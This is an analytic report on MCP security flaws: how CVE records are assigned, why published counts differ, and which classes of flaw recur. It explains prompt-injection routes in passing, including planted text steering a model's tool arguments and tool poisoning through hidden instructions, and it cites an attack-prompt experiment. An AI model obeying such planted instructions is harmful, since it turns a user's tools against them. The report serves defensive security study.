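# Disclosed vulnerabilities in the Model Context Protocol ecosystem: what the CVE and advisory record shows

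## How a flaw in an MCP tool becomes a public record

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to discover and call external tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in late 2024. MCP lets a chatbot or coding agent read files, query a database or post to a team's chat using the same message format, regardless of who wrote the tool. Since 2025, flaws in the programs that exchange these messages have appeared in public vulnerability records, chiefly the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, an international catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed flaw in a named product its own identifier, such as CVE-2026-0621. The list covers all kinds of software and added 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), so MCP flaws are a small part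 of it.

### One tool call, part by part

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to find every mention of a customer in a folder of notes. The assistant contains an MCP client, the part of an AI application that connects to tools. (The term also covers the whole application, since a flaw in either exposes the same person.) The client connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools. Many servers run on the user's computer, where the client starts them as ordinary processes. Others run remotely, and the client reaches them over the web.

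The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns a name, a plain-language description and a set of expected arguments for each tool, and the client passes these to the language model as text. The model then outputs a request, say to call a tool named "search_notes" with a folder and a search term. The client may ask the user to approve the call before sending it to the server. The server opens the files, runs the search and returns the result. The client adds that result to the model's input, and the model answers or requests another call.

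A local server normally runs with the user's own permissions, so it can read or delete whatever the user can unless it is sandboxed. If its code inserts the search term into a shell command without checking it, anybody who controls the search term can run commands on the machine. This could be someone other than the user, because a sentence planted in one of the notes may be enough to make the model request a search the attacker chose. A remote server cannot access the laptop directly, but it often holds database passwords or access tokens and can reach its internal network. The client reads the configuration that lists which programs to start, stores login tokens and enforces the approval step. A mistake in the client can launch an attacker's program before the model produces any output.

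Developers usually build clients and servers with an SDK, a shared code library that parses messages and manages the connection. CVE-2026-0621, published in January 2026, describes a bug in the MCP project's TypeScript SDK. Certain input makes a pattern-matching routine run so long that the program can stop responding. Any program that uses the routine has the bug.

### From private report to public record

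Someone who finds a flaw in an MCP tool normally reports it to the maintainer in private, so that a fix can be ready before attackers hear of it. The finder largely decides how long to wait before making it public. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026, do not prescribe a disclosure policy.

Ninety days has long been a common disclosure deadline, but Anthropic, which now finds flaws in other people's software in bulk, is shortening its own. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027, on the grounds that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Flaws under active attack keep their seven-day deadline. Anthropic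 will agree a timetable with the vendor if a fix requires a change to a specification. This exception could matter for MCP because a weakness may lie in the protocol itself rather than in any one implementation.

If the maintainer confirms the flaw, they write a fix and decide how to announce it. They usually publish a security advisory, which describes the flaw, the affected versions and the version that fixes it. On GitHub, the draft advisory stays private while the maintainer and the finder work on the fix, and the maintainer can request a CVE identifier from the same page. The advisory also has a GitHub identifier, beginning with GHSA, whether or not it gets a CVE identifier. None of these steps is compulsory. A maintainer can also include the fix in the next release without announcing it, which leaves no advisory to count.

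Many findings never become public records. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws its models find in other people's software generally lists 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of those had then been sent to maintainers. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 directly, which may include false positives.

A CVE identifier comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to assign identifiers within a stated scope. The CNA first decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The program's rules define this as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows somebody to violate a security policy. How well that definition fits text that misleads a language model is a separate question.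 If the CNA finds a vulnerability, it assigns an identifier, and it must publish the record within 72 hours of making the identifier public. No fix is required, but the flaw must also be described publicly elsewhere, because the rules do not allow a CVE record to be the only first disclosure.

Other bodies may then add to the record. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in CVE records and adds severity scores, weakness types and product lists to some of them. Since April 2026, it has done this for a narrower set of records, according to *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* on the security blog flyingpenguin. The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs its own service, Vulnrichment. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a June 2026 CISA directive names Vulnrichment as the publisher of the scores that determine how urgently federal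 agencies must patch.

A value added to a CVE record can contradict the original. GitHub, acting as CNA, rated CVE-2025-65104 as requiring local access and some existing privileges to exploit. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026) shows that NVD analysts changed those values to network access and no privileges. The stated reason for changing the access value was a lack of available information, which partly accounts for the more severe rating.

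CNAs also withdraw records. One assigned CVE-2026-35022 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent and an MCP client, but later rejected it because the program's help text documents the behaviour and warns about it. Vulners, which aggregates vulnerability data, displays the rejection beside a non-CVE entry, PT-2026-30708, that describes a command injection in the same software. A count based on an aggregator may therefore include flaws whose CVE records have been withdrawn.

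### Who may assign the identifier

The CNA with the most fitting scope, often the product's maker, has the right of first refusal to assign an identifier. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

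Many large vendors are CNAs for their own products, but a hobbyist who publishes an MCP server almost certainly isn't one, so CVE identifiers for community code usually come from an outside CNA. GitHub is a CNA and assigns identifiers to public projects on its site when a maintainer requests one through a draft advisory. This works well if the maintainer is responsive and cares about CVEs.

A finder who gets no answer can go to a third party such as VulnCheck or VulDB, vulnerability-intelligence businesses that are CNAs and take reports from outside finders. Such a CNA typically has a scope like that of the cloud-security firm Wiz. The CVE Program's *Wiz Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2024) lists that scope as flaws in Wiz's own products, plus flaws that Wiz discovers or receives reports of, provided no other CNA's scope covers them. The CNA does not need the maintainer's consent,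 though the rules ask it to make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier.

If no listed CNA covers a vulnerability, the request goes to the CNA of last resort. The CVE Program's *MITRE Corporation* entry lists MITRE, a US non-profit that is also the programme's secretariat, in this role. MITRE prefers requests from the supplier, but it accepts one from the finder when the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached. The requester has to identify the affected product, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and new. MITRE then checks, as far as is practical, that reasonable evidence exists and that the essential details are public. It does not mediate between the finder and the supplier.

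The last-resort route is under strain. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), Daniel Larson of CISA said that assigners were working from incomplete technical information and that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it is unclear who is responsible for the CVE. Small MCP servers that their authors no longer maintain would fit that description.

The CVE Program's rules also determine how many identifiers a single mistake produces, which affects any count of vulnerabilities. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one identifier, but ten servers whose developers each made the same mistake independently should get ten. When a flaw comes from following a specification, the number depends on whether there is a secure way to use the specification. If there is, each known vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier. Otherwise, one identifier covers them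 all. A single weakness in MCP's design could therefore become one record or several dozen, depending on whether a CNA decides that a secure way exists. The rules' revision history lists no change to this test since version 4.0.0 of May 2024, so it appears to have applied for as long as MCP has existed.

### What a record contains

Later counts of MCP flaws all draw on the same few fields.

| Field | What it holds | Status under the current rules |
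|---|---|---|
| Description | A prose summary of the flaw | Required |
| Affected product and versions | At least one named product, with versions or dates | Product required; fixed versions recommended |
| Weakness type (CWE) | The kind of mistake, from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue | Some type or cause required; a CWE entry recommended |
| Severity (CVSS) | A rating from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System | Optional |
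| Public reference | A link to an advisory or other account of the flaw | Required |
| Assigner | The CNA responsible for the record | Part of the record's metadata |
| Dates | Reservation of the identifier, publication, last update | Part of the record's metadata |

One example of a reasonably full record is CVE-2026-22561, which covers a flaw in the Windows installer for Claude. According to the copy at CVELogic, another aggregator, installer versions before 1.1.3363 load library files from their own folder, so an attacker who plants a malicious one there can run code with elevated privileges. The entry has a severity score of 4.7, a publication date of 31 March 2026 and an update date of 10 May.

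Many records contain less detail. They usually lack a CVSS score or a CWE identifier, and how often this happens depends a good deal on the assigner. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) counted 261 CNAs on its May 2026 data enrichment recognition list, which is for CNAs that regularly supply both. MITRE, as CNA of last resort, tends to omit them. It works "breadth-first", covering more flaws in less detail, because scoring another party's product takes a lot of effort and the flaws that reach it are more likely to be low-risk ones in software with few users. Community MCP servers often have few users, so their records are probably more likely than those of vendor products to lack a score, and an average severity across MCP records would overrepresent the better-documented products.

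Version 4.2.0 of the rules adds another exception, which lets a CNA publish a record without the type of flaw if it states that it cannot yet determine it. The CNA must supply the type once it has enough information. Product names cause problems even when the field is filled in. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, a supplier of open-source software, complained of inconsistent naming and incomplete identifiers, which make it hard to match a flaw in a component with the products that contain it.

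No standard field marks a product as MCP software, so anyone counting MCP flaws has to search descriptions and product names for keywords and then remove the false matches. None of the three dates in the table shows when the maintainer first heard of the flaw or when the fix was made. A CNA may base the year in the identifier on when the flaw was disclosed, when the record was published or when the number was reserved, so a flaw with a 2025 identifier may have entered the public list in 2026.

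### New assigners in 2026

Three changes in 2026 brought AI organisations into the business of assigning identifiers, though two of them reach less far than the headlines suggest.

Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), which is a news analysis and not a notice from the programme. The article gives the scope as software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. It also presents the designation as a way to process the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's models find in other people's code, but a CNA for its own products cannot assign identifiers to flaws in somebody else's MCP server. Claude Code is clearly in scope. The MCP SDKs are less clear, because Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December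 2025, though "maintains or distributes" might still cover them. If Callahan's date is right, any identifiers issued before then for flaws in Anthropic's software came from another assigner.

Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) reported in April that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit working on AI agent security, had also gained CNA status. TechInformed quotes the CSA's description of its initial scope as "addressing vulnerabilities in our software tools", so for now it has no authority over other organisations' MCP products.

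The change that could have the widest reach is the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which would let leading AI companies assign identifiers for flaws they find in other suppliers' products. The pilot would run for an initial six months and end with a formal review. The document doesn't name the participating companies. They could not assign identifiers for a supplier that is a CNA, and if a product's security policy names a different CNA, they must try to work with that one first. For any other supplier, the company must explain that the supplier may choose its own CNA, and can assign and publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. Most community MCP servers would fall into this last group.

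Participants also have to meet a higher standard than ordinary CNAs. The pilot requires reproducible evidence, human validation and a complete CWE classification, so its records should have fewer of the gaps found in last-resort records. Some MCP flaws could be excluded, because participants should not assign an identifier when untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world security relevance. People could disagree about whether this rule excludes a flaw in an MCP server that was written for one person's laptop and later exposed to a network.

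## How many vulnerabilities have been recorded, and why the counts differ

Published totals of MCP vulnerabilities for 2025 and the first weeks of 2026 range from 24 to 315. The totals cover roughly the same period, so most of the gap comes from differences in where people searched, what they classed as MCP software and what they counted as one vulnerability.

### The published totals

The smallest of the main totals comes from *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* by He, Patel and Wang (2026), who work at the payments company Visa and the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. They searched the CVE list for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and kept 24 records disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026, covering servers, clients and SDKs. This total is also the easiest to check because the paper lists all 24 identifiers.

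Shi, Fu and colleagues at Tongji University (2026) looked only at servers. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, they searched the NVD for "MCP" in February 2026 and kept the 35 of 116 entries that concerned open-source MCP servers. They then checked the GitHub repositories of 100 popular servers. The 25 security advisories there overlapped with the NVD records, but 147 issues yielded 18 valid reports with no CVE, which brought the dataset to 53 flaws in 45 servers.

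The two larger totals come from companies that sell security products. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues), a report from Trend Micro's TrendAI unit, counts 95 CVEs in MCP servers for 2025. The team filtered a database of 330,239 CVEs by keyword and had a language model check the matches. Wallarm, which sells protection for APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), published the *API ThreatStats Report 2026* (2026). It counts 315 "MCP-related" vulnerabilities for the same year, out of 67,058 security bulletins.

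Patch Day Alert's *50 CVEs in 18 months is not a growing pain* reports that the Vulnerable MCP Project, a public catalogue, held over 50 known vulnerabilities about 18 months after MCP's release, 13 of them critical. *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup*, a blog post by Dumbris (2026), lists nine CVEs for the first quarter of 2026 and none for 2024 or 2025.

| Tally | Search and filter | What it counts | Period or cut-off | Total |
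|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | CVE list, "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol"; three rounds of review | CVE records in servers, clients and SDKs | January 2025 to February 2026 | 24 |
| Shi and colleagues | NVD, "MCP"; two authors select open-source servers; issues in 100 GitHub repositories | CVE records and GitHub issues, servers only | February 2026 | 35 + 18 |
| Girnus and colleagues | 330,239 CVEs; keywords, then a language model | CVE records tagged as MCP servers | 2025, queried 28 January 2026 | 95 |
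| Wallarm | 67,058 security bulletins; "MCP-related" left undefined | Vulnerabilities | 2025 | 315 |
| Vulnerable MCP Project | Catalogue entries | Flaws and demonstrated attacks, many with no CVE | About 18 months after release | Over 50 |
| Dumbris | NVD, GitHub advisories, vendor pages | CVE records | January to March 2026 | 9 |

The last two rows need the most care. Dumbris is wrong about 2025, because CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in Anthropic's debugging tool MCP Inspector, became public in June of that year. Two of the nine 2026 entries are provisional, taken from an advisory tracker before they had scores.

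The Vulnerable MCP Project lists "over 50 known vulnerabilities", many of which have no CVE, but Patch Day Alert's title calls them "50 CVEs". *mcp-security-workshop* (2026), a catalogue compiled on 31 March 2026, links to many of the project's entries, including demonstrations of tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. The catalogue gives no CVE identifier for these demonstrations.

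### From 119 search results to 24 records

The abbreviation MCP was in use long before the protocol. In semiconductor packaging it usually stands for "multi-chip package", and it also appears in Linux driver names, industrial control systems and healthcare software. A keyword search for "MCP" returns results for these uses along with those for the protocol.

He et al. found 119 records in their search. They removed 11 that were duplicates or that the CVE list marked as reserved or rejected, leaving 108. They then read each record's description and kept the record only if the description explicitly mentioned MCP in an AI context, such as an MCP server or an agent. This removed 72 records, two-thirds of the 108, and left 36.

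Of the 36 records that were about the right MCP, the authors dropped eight that mentioned it only in passing and weren't tied to a particular server, client, SDK or platform, which left 28. They then removed four with incomplete information or unconfirmed status, which left 24. This last step probably underrepresents small community projects, because their records tend to be less complete.

The 119 exclude any flaw whose description doesn't use the term. For example, a record for a coding agent may name the agent but not MCP, even if the bug is in the part that connects to servers. Any keyword count has this problem, and it probably affects clients more than servers, because servers tend to have "mcp" in their names.

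To test the filter, the authors drew 30 of the excluded records for two researchers to review. The paper reports that both agreed with every exclusion. This is not quite consistent with the 96.7% agreement rate it also gives, which would be 29 out of 30. A more important limitation is that the sample contained only excluded records, so it could not reveal any records that the authors had wrongly kept.

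### Auditing the list of 24

The list includes at least one such record. He and colleagues label CVE-2025-68205 as a server flaw of type "Other" and assign it none of their three root causes. NVD's *CVE-2025-68205 Detail* (2025) describes a bug in the Linux kernel's nvhdmi-mcp sound driver. A copy-and-paste error swapped two functions, so the kernel used an audio object before it was initialised. CVE Program's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025) lists Linux as the assigner and 16 December 2025 as the publication date. The flaw is unrelated to the Model Context Protocol, so the true total is at most 23, and the server count falls from 11 to 10.

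There are also gaps. The paper's abstract states that the filter retained "all known high-severity MCP cases identified in public advisories". Two of the best-known cases are missing from the printed list:

- CVE-2025-6514, in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients to remote servers. Pico, in *MCP Security Vulnerabilities in 2026*, gives it a severity score of 9.6 and puts the affected downloads at over 437,000. The paper's own reference list includes a report on this flaw.
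- CVE-2025-49596, the MCP Inspector flaw, which *mcp-security-workshop* lists with a score of 9.4. The paper's review of earlier work calls it critical.

Other public sources include vulnerabilities that aren't among the 24. Shi and colleagues use CVE-2025-5276, in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, as their main worked example. *mcp-security-workshop* lists three more: CVE-2025-66416 in the official Python SDK, CVE-2025-64443 in MCP Gateway and CVE-2025-59163 in the Vet server. The aggregator page *r-huijts — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* lists CVE-2026-2178, a command injection in xcode-mcp-server, with a publication date of 8 February 2026, which is also within the study's window.

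The list seems to cover the last weeks of 2025 far better than the spring and summer, when researchers published some of the most serious early flaws, and the paper doesn't explain why. CVE numbers rise roughly with the date on which a CNA reserves them, though CNAs often reserve them in blocks. Of the list's 17 identifiers from 2025, 13 have numbers above 66,000, and the Linux record, numbered 68205, dates from mid-December. Most of the missing 2025 cases have lower numbers.

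The paper's dates cannot settle it either. The authors had only a year for 20 of the 24 records, and their software turned each year into 1 January. They say this explains the 14 records in January 2025, but then describe the seven in January 2026 as the next clear burst. All 20 year-only records must fall in one of those two months, and at most 14 can be in January 2025, so at least six of the seven in January 2026 must be artefacts too. Exact dates were available, since every published CVE record has one.

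The study is still useful because it is the only one of the four main tallies that a reader can check record by record from the paper alone, which is how these errors came to light. It is best read as a sample of about two dozen MCP flaws and does not support a statement such as "MCP had 24 vulnerabilities by February 2026".

### Why similar searches gave such different totals

Two teams searched at about the same time and got almost the same number of results, 119 for He and colleagues and 116 for Shi and colleagues. But He and colleagues kept only 11 server records, while Shi and colleagues kept 35. The first round of review left He and colleagues with 36 records of all kinds, just one more than Shi and colleagues found for open-source servers alone.

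The two sets of results may have differed more than their sizes suggest, since one came from the CVE list and the other from the NVD. But the counts more likely differ because He and colleagues applied a stricter test. They required the description to put MCP explicitly in an AI context, which a terse record that names only "the function validateUrl of the file index.ts" in a small server could fail to do. If their 13 client and SDK records are not among the other team's 35, the two papers together cover at least 48 distinct CVEs.

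TrendAI's count of 95 is higher still, although it covers only servers and stops at the end of 2025. A plain search for "MCP" cannot have produced it, because such a search returned fewer than 120 records two months later, and He and colleagues found most of their records irrelevant. Girnus and colleagues must have used broader search terms, or their language model accepted records that a human reviewer would have rejected.

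TrendAI's figures give some evidence of loose matching. Its report counts 102 MCP server CVEs from 2018 to 2025, of which 95 are from 2025. The other seven should be from earlier years rather than 2026, because the yearly figures for all AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025 add up to exactly 6,086, the size of the whole dataset. But the same report lists no MCP server CVEs for 2024 or any earlier year, and elsewhere describes the total before 2025 as "near zero". A record from 2023 or before would predate the protocol, so it would almost certainly be about some other MCP. Either the model wrongly matched seven records or one of the totals is wrong. An error of seven in 102 would not change the overall result much, but this is the only place where outsiders can test the filter.

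Wallarm's count of 315 is hard to compare with CVE counts because it is based on bulletins. Its 67,058 bulletins outnumber the 48,164 CVEs that TrendAI counts for 2025 by 39%, so a bulletin cannot be the same thing as a CVE record. The same flaw may appear in a vendor notice, a GitHub advisory and a CVE record, and some bulletins will describe flaws that have no CVE. The total would depend heavily on how Wallarm handled duplicates.

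The bigger pool does not fully explain Wallarm's bigger MCP figure, though. Wallarm found 2,185 AI vulnerabilities in 2025 and TrendAI found 2,130, but Wallarm classed 14% of its total as MCP-related, about three times the 4.5% or so that TrendAI classed as MCP servers. "MCP-related" could include clients, SDKs and any AI product that supports the protocol, and Wallarm does not define the term in its chapter on MCP.

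Wallarm's growth figure is even harder to use. Wallarm reported in its third-quarter review that MCP vulnerabilities had grown by 270% since the second quarter of 2025, but it had not tracked MCP separately before then and worked out the earlier figure afterwards. That could mean a rise from 10 to 37 or from 50 to 185.

### One mistake, one identifier or several

Even with an agreed definition of MCP software, the count depends on how CNAs divide flaws into identifiers. Under the CVE Program's rules, two flaws get separate identifiers if one can be fixed without fixing the other. Anthropic's mcp-server-git, a small server that runs the version-control program Git, has three identifiers in the list of 24 (CVE-2025-68143, CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145), so it accounts for an eighth of that dataset.

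DNS rebinding shows how the rules work across products. A malicious web page tricks the browser into treating a program on the user's computer as part of the attacker's site, and can then send commands to a local MCP server that accepts any request from the same machine. The official TypeScript and Python SDKs both lacked the check that would stop this. They share no code, so they have separate identifiers, CVE-2025-66414 and CVE-2025-66416. The Java and Go SDKs had the same kind of weakness, and CNAs assigned them CVE-2026-35568 and CVE-2026-34742.

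That makes four records for essentially one oversight. A server built with the vulnerable TypeScript SDK, however, adds nothing to the count, because it shares the SDK's identifier and the rules forbid CNAs from treating a dependency update as a separate vulnerability. The number of exposed installations behind a single record may therefore range from a few, for a hobby project, to very many, for an SDK.

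Under the rules, a CNA should assign one identifier when it isn't clear whether two issues can be fixed separately, but several when it isn't clear whether two products share the vulnerable code. The second rule could inflate the MCP total where developers of small servers have copied code from one another without saying so.

Incomplete fixes can also affect the count, because the rules let a CNA either give the remaining weakness a new identifier or keep the old one. For example, the maintainer of Markdownify patched CVE-2025-5276 by blocking requests to private network addresses, but Shi and colleagues report that a user later pointed out ways to bypass the filter. CNAs can also merge or split identifiers after publication, so the same search may give a different total a year later.

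### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists gives a rough idea of how many records both have missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. If the second list is a fair sample of all records, the share of it that also appears in the first list estimates the share of all records that the first list covers. So if the lists contain n1 and n2 records and have m in common, the estimated total is n1 × n2 / m.

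For early 2026, He and colleagues have seven records and Dumbris has nine. The two sets share only CVE-2026-23744, in a tool called MCPJam Inspector. The formula gives 7 × 9 / 1 = 63.

This figure is extremely fragile because it rests on a single match. A second shared record would halve it to about 32, and leaving out Dumbris's two provisional entries would lower it to 49. A standard correction for small samples, which adds one to each count before dividing and subtracts one at the end, gives (8 × 10 / 2) − 1 = 39. Dumbris also covers March, while He and colleagues do not, so a March record could not appear in both lists. This reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

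Without the Linux driver, He and colleagues have 16 records with 2025 identifiers. *mcp-security-workshop* gives CVE identifiers for six DNS rebinding flaws, and only CVE-2025-66414 is in both lists. A similar comparison for 2025 therefore gives an estimate of 16 × 6 / 1 = 96, which is very close to TrendAI's 95, though the match is probably luck. The catalogue lists a flaw in Microsoft's Playwright server as CVE-2025-53034, and He and colleagues list a DNS rebinding flaw in a server as CVE-2025-9611. If these are the same flaw, both lists would share two flaws and the estimate would drop to 48. The estimate also assumes that the original search was as good at finding DNS rebinding flaws as any other class.

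The method also assumes that the lists are independent, which lists of vulnerabilities rarely are. Compilers read the same databases and news coverage, so a well-known flaw is likely to be in both lists and an obscure one in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Searches for "MCP" also miss every record that doesn't contain those letters, and comparing lists built from such searches can't account for the missing records. Because the mismatched periods instead make the estimate too high, the safest reading is that the short lists have missed more vulnerabilities than they found.

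### Growth in 2026

The published totals for 2026 cannot be read as one running count. CloudTweaks' *MCP Security* (2026) reported over 30 CVEs for January and February, while He and colleagues listed seven for the same months. Pico counted over 40 from January to April, and Forkast's *The Structural Cost of the MCP Security Crisis* also reported over 40, but by early August. If those last two totals belonged to the same count, they would mean that almost no MCP flaws were disclosed between April and August.

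That is false. CVEFeed's *MCP REGISTRY* lists five CVEs in the official MCP Registry, the project's directory of servers, all published on 14 May 2026. Writers have more likely been repeating "over 40" from one another since the spring. He and colleagues now keep a maintained version of their dataset on Hugging Face. It contains more than the 24 records, though the paper doesn't give its size.

TrendAI forecast 180 to 280 MCP server CVEs for 2026, 89% to 195% more than its own figure for 2025. Only a new count by the same method could test that forecast. The "over 40" figure uses a different filter, so comparing the two would make the forecast look far too high when the gap may come from the counting method.

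The number of CVEs recorded across all products has more than doubled in a year. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 CVEs for 2026 on the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by the day before, and Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) also reports the total passing 100,000. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, had forecast 66,000 for the year, and the count passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*.

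Disclosures rose faster as the year went on. Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that Google's analysts counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August. Zero Day Clock, which uses the publication dates in the CVE Program's data, recorded 57,883 for the first eight months. Comparing that total with CVE.ICU's November figure implies around 16,000 a month from September onward, though the two counters differ somewhat.

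If CVE.ICU's average daily rate for the year so far holds through December, the CVE list will grow by about 112,000 records in 2026, or 2.3 times the 2025 total. If MCP servers kept their 2025 share of all CVEs, TrendAI's 2025 count of 95 would rise to roughly 220 in 2026, near the middle of its forecast of 180 to 280. In January, that forecast implied that MCP flaws would multiply much faster than software flaws in general, but by November it implied growth at about the average rate.

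The causes of the general rise in CVEs also make it risky to treat a larger MCP count as a sign that MCP software is getting worse. KIberblick reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The increase extends to large companies as well as hobby projects. In *Disclosed CVEs*, an Epoch AI analysis, Emberson (2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Zero Day Clock adds that the CVE Program has let more organisations issue identifiers, which raises the number of records even if the software stays the same.

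Small MCP servers are easy to search this way because their code is public and short, and the same few mistakes recur. On releasealert.dev, for example, neighbouring entries have matching scores and each places a flaw in "the component MCP Interface" of a little-known project. One report has gone unanswered, and the fix for another flaw has not been merged. Many flaws remain to be found. Forkast cites a scan of 19,000 MCP servers by the Zero Day Initiative, TrendAI's bug-bounty programme, which estimated by extrapolation that between 600 and 1,650 of them are exploitable.

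## What kinds of flaws are recorded

Most recorded MCP flaws are of kinds that web developers have known for decades. The most common is the taint-style flaw, in which a program passes text from an untrusted source to a sensitive operation, such as running a shell command or accessing a file, without adequate checks. Shi and colleagues put 43 of their 53 server flaws in this group.

In MCP, the untrusted text usually reaches the server as arguments written by the language model, which planted instructions can influence.

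### What enters, where it goes and what results

In command injection, untrusted text becomes part of an operating-system command, so an attacker can run programs with the server's permissions. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69256* (2025) describes a typical case in the "list-projects" tool of an MCP server that comes with the Serverless Framework, a kit for deploying cloud applications. The server put the tool's parameters, unchecked, into a command that it ran in a shell. A semicolon in a parameter can end the intended command and let an attacker add another.

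Argument injection is closely related to command injection. The attacker adds an option to a command that the server was already going to run. Anthropic's mcp-server-git passed arguments for its git_diff tool straight to Git, so a value written like an option could change what Git did. He et al. classify this flaw, CVE-2025-68144, as command injection.

In code injection, an attacker's text ends up inside source code that a program later runs. It differs from command injection in that a programming language's interpreter runs the text, rather than the operating system's shell. The result is often the same, since code can usually start other programs.

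In a path traversal attack, the attacker can use a file path containing "../", which means "one folder up", to get out of the folder that a tool is supposed to stay in and read or change other files. The operator of mcp-server-git could restrict it to one repository, but the server did not properly check tool arguments against that limit, so a path such as "../another-repo/.git" could reach a different repository (CVE-2025-68145).

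In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker supplies a web address, or part of one, and the server fetches it. The server often runs inside a company's network or cloud account, so the attacker can reach systems closed to outsiders. A common target is 169.254.169.254, an internal address from which a cloud machine can obtain its own access credentials. The "webpage-to-markdown" tool in Markdownify, for example, originally checked only that the address was not empty.

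SQL injection works the same way, but the untrusted text changes a database query. The attacker can then read or alter records that the tool should not touch.

When authorisation is missing, the server carries out an ordinary, well-formed request from someone who should not be able to make it. Datasets often put missing authentication, where the server never checks who is making the request, in the same class. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide from a maker of web-testing tools, gives the example of a server that hides a tool from some users but doesn't stop them from calling it.

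DNS rebinding also uses ordinary requests, sent by a malicious web page through the victim's browser. After the page loads, the attacker points the page's domain at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so the browser treats a local MCP server as part of the same site.

### The published distributions

He and colleagues and Shi and colleagues give full breakdowns by class. TrendAI gives only a combined share for injection.

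| Class | He and colleagues (24 records; servers, clients, SDKs) | Shi and colleagues (53 flaws; servers only) | Girnus and colleagues (TrendAI; MCP servers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 | 27 | Over 60%, with code injection |
| Code injection | No such label | 2 | Included above |
| Remote code execution | 4 | No such label | Not given |
| Path traversal | 5 | 9 | Not given |
| Unauthorised access | 2 | 6 | Not given |
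| DNS rebinding | 2 | 4 | Not given |
| SSRF | 0 | 3 | Not given |
| SQL injection | 0 | 2 | Not given |
| Other | 4 | 0 | Not given |

The four "other" records are the slow pattern matching in the TypeScript SDK, a cross-site scripting flaw (an attacker's script runs in the victim's application), a hard-coded credential, and the flaw in the Linux sound driver, which is unrelated to MCP.

In the Shi dataset, command and code injection together account for 29 of 53 (55%), the closest match to TrendAI's figure of "over 60%". It is unclear how many records TrendAI's percentage is based on. Girnus and colleagues had weakness types for only 664 of their 6,086 AI-related CVEs and do not state how many of the 664 were for MCP servers. If MCP server CVEs had weakness types at the average rate, about 11 of the 102 would have them, and "over 60%" could mean seven records.

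The real number is probably higher, but it is unlikely to be all 102. The three weakness types in TrendAI's MCP figure (CWE-77, CWE-78 and CWE-94) account for 104 entries across all the AI software in the report. If every MCP record had a weakness type, at least 62 of those entries would have to be for MCP servers, leaving at most 42 for all other AI software combined.

Shi and colleagues also recorded when each attack takes effect. In 40 cases it was at tool invocation, when the server runs a tool with the arguments it has received, and in the other 13 it was at tool registration, when the server sends its list of tools to the client. They take the 40 invocation cases as a sign of how much depends on arguments written by a model. They also built 792 attack prompts from the taint-style flaws and tried them on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With no defence, 57% of the attempts succeeded.

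That experiment shows that a model can deliver the attack, but not all of the 40 cases require a model. As PortSwigger points out, an MCP server accepts requests from any client that can send them, so an attacker who can reach a remote server may be able to call the vulnerable tool directly.

He and colleagues instead tagged their 24 records by root cause. They tagged 18 for insufficient input validation, four for inadequate access control and three for a gap in the protocol. The tags total 25 because two records have two each and the Linux driver has none. One of those two records, CVE-2026-22252 in the chat application LibreChat, is tagged for both input validation and access control. Without the driver, input validation applies to 18 of 23 records, or 78%.

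### One flaw, several labels

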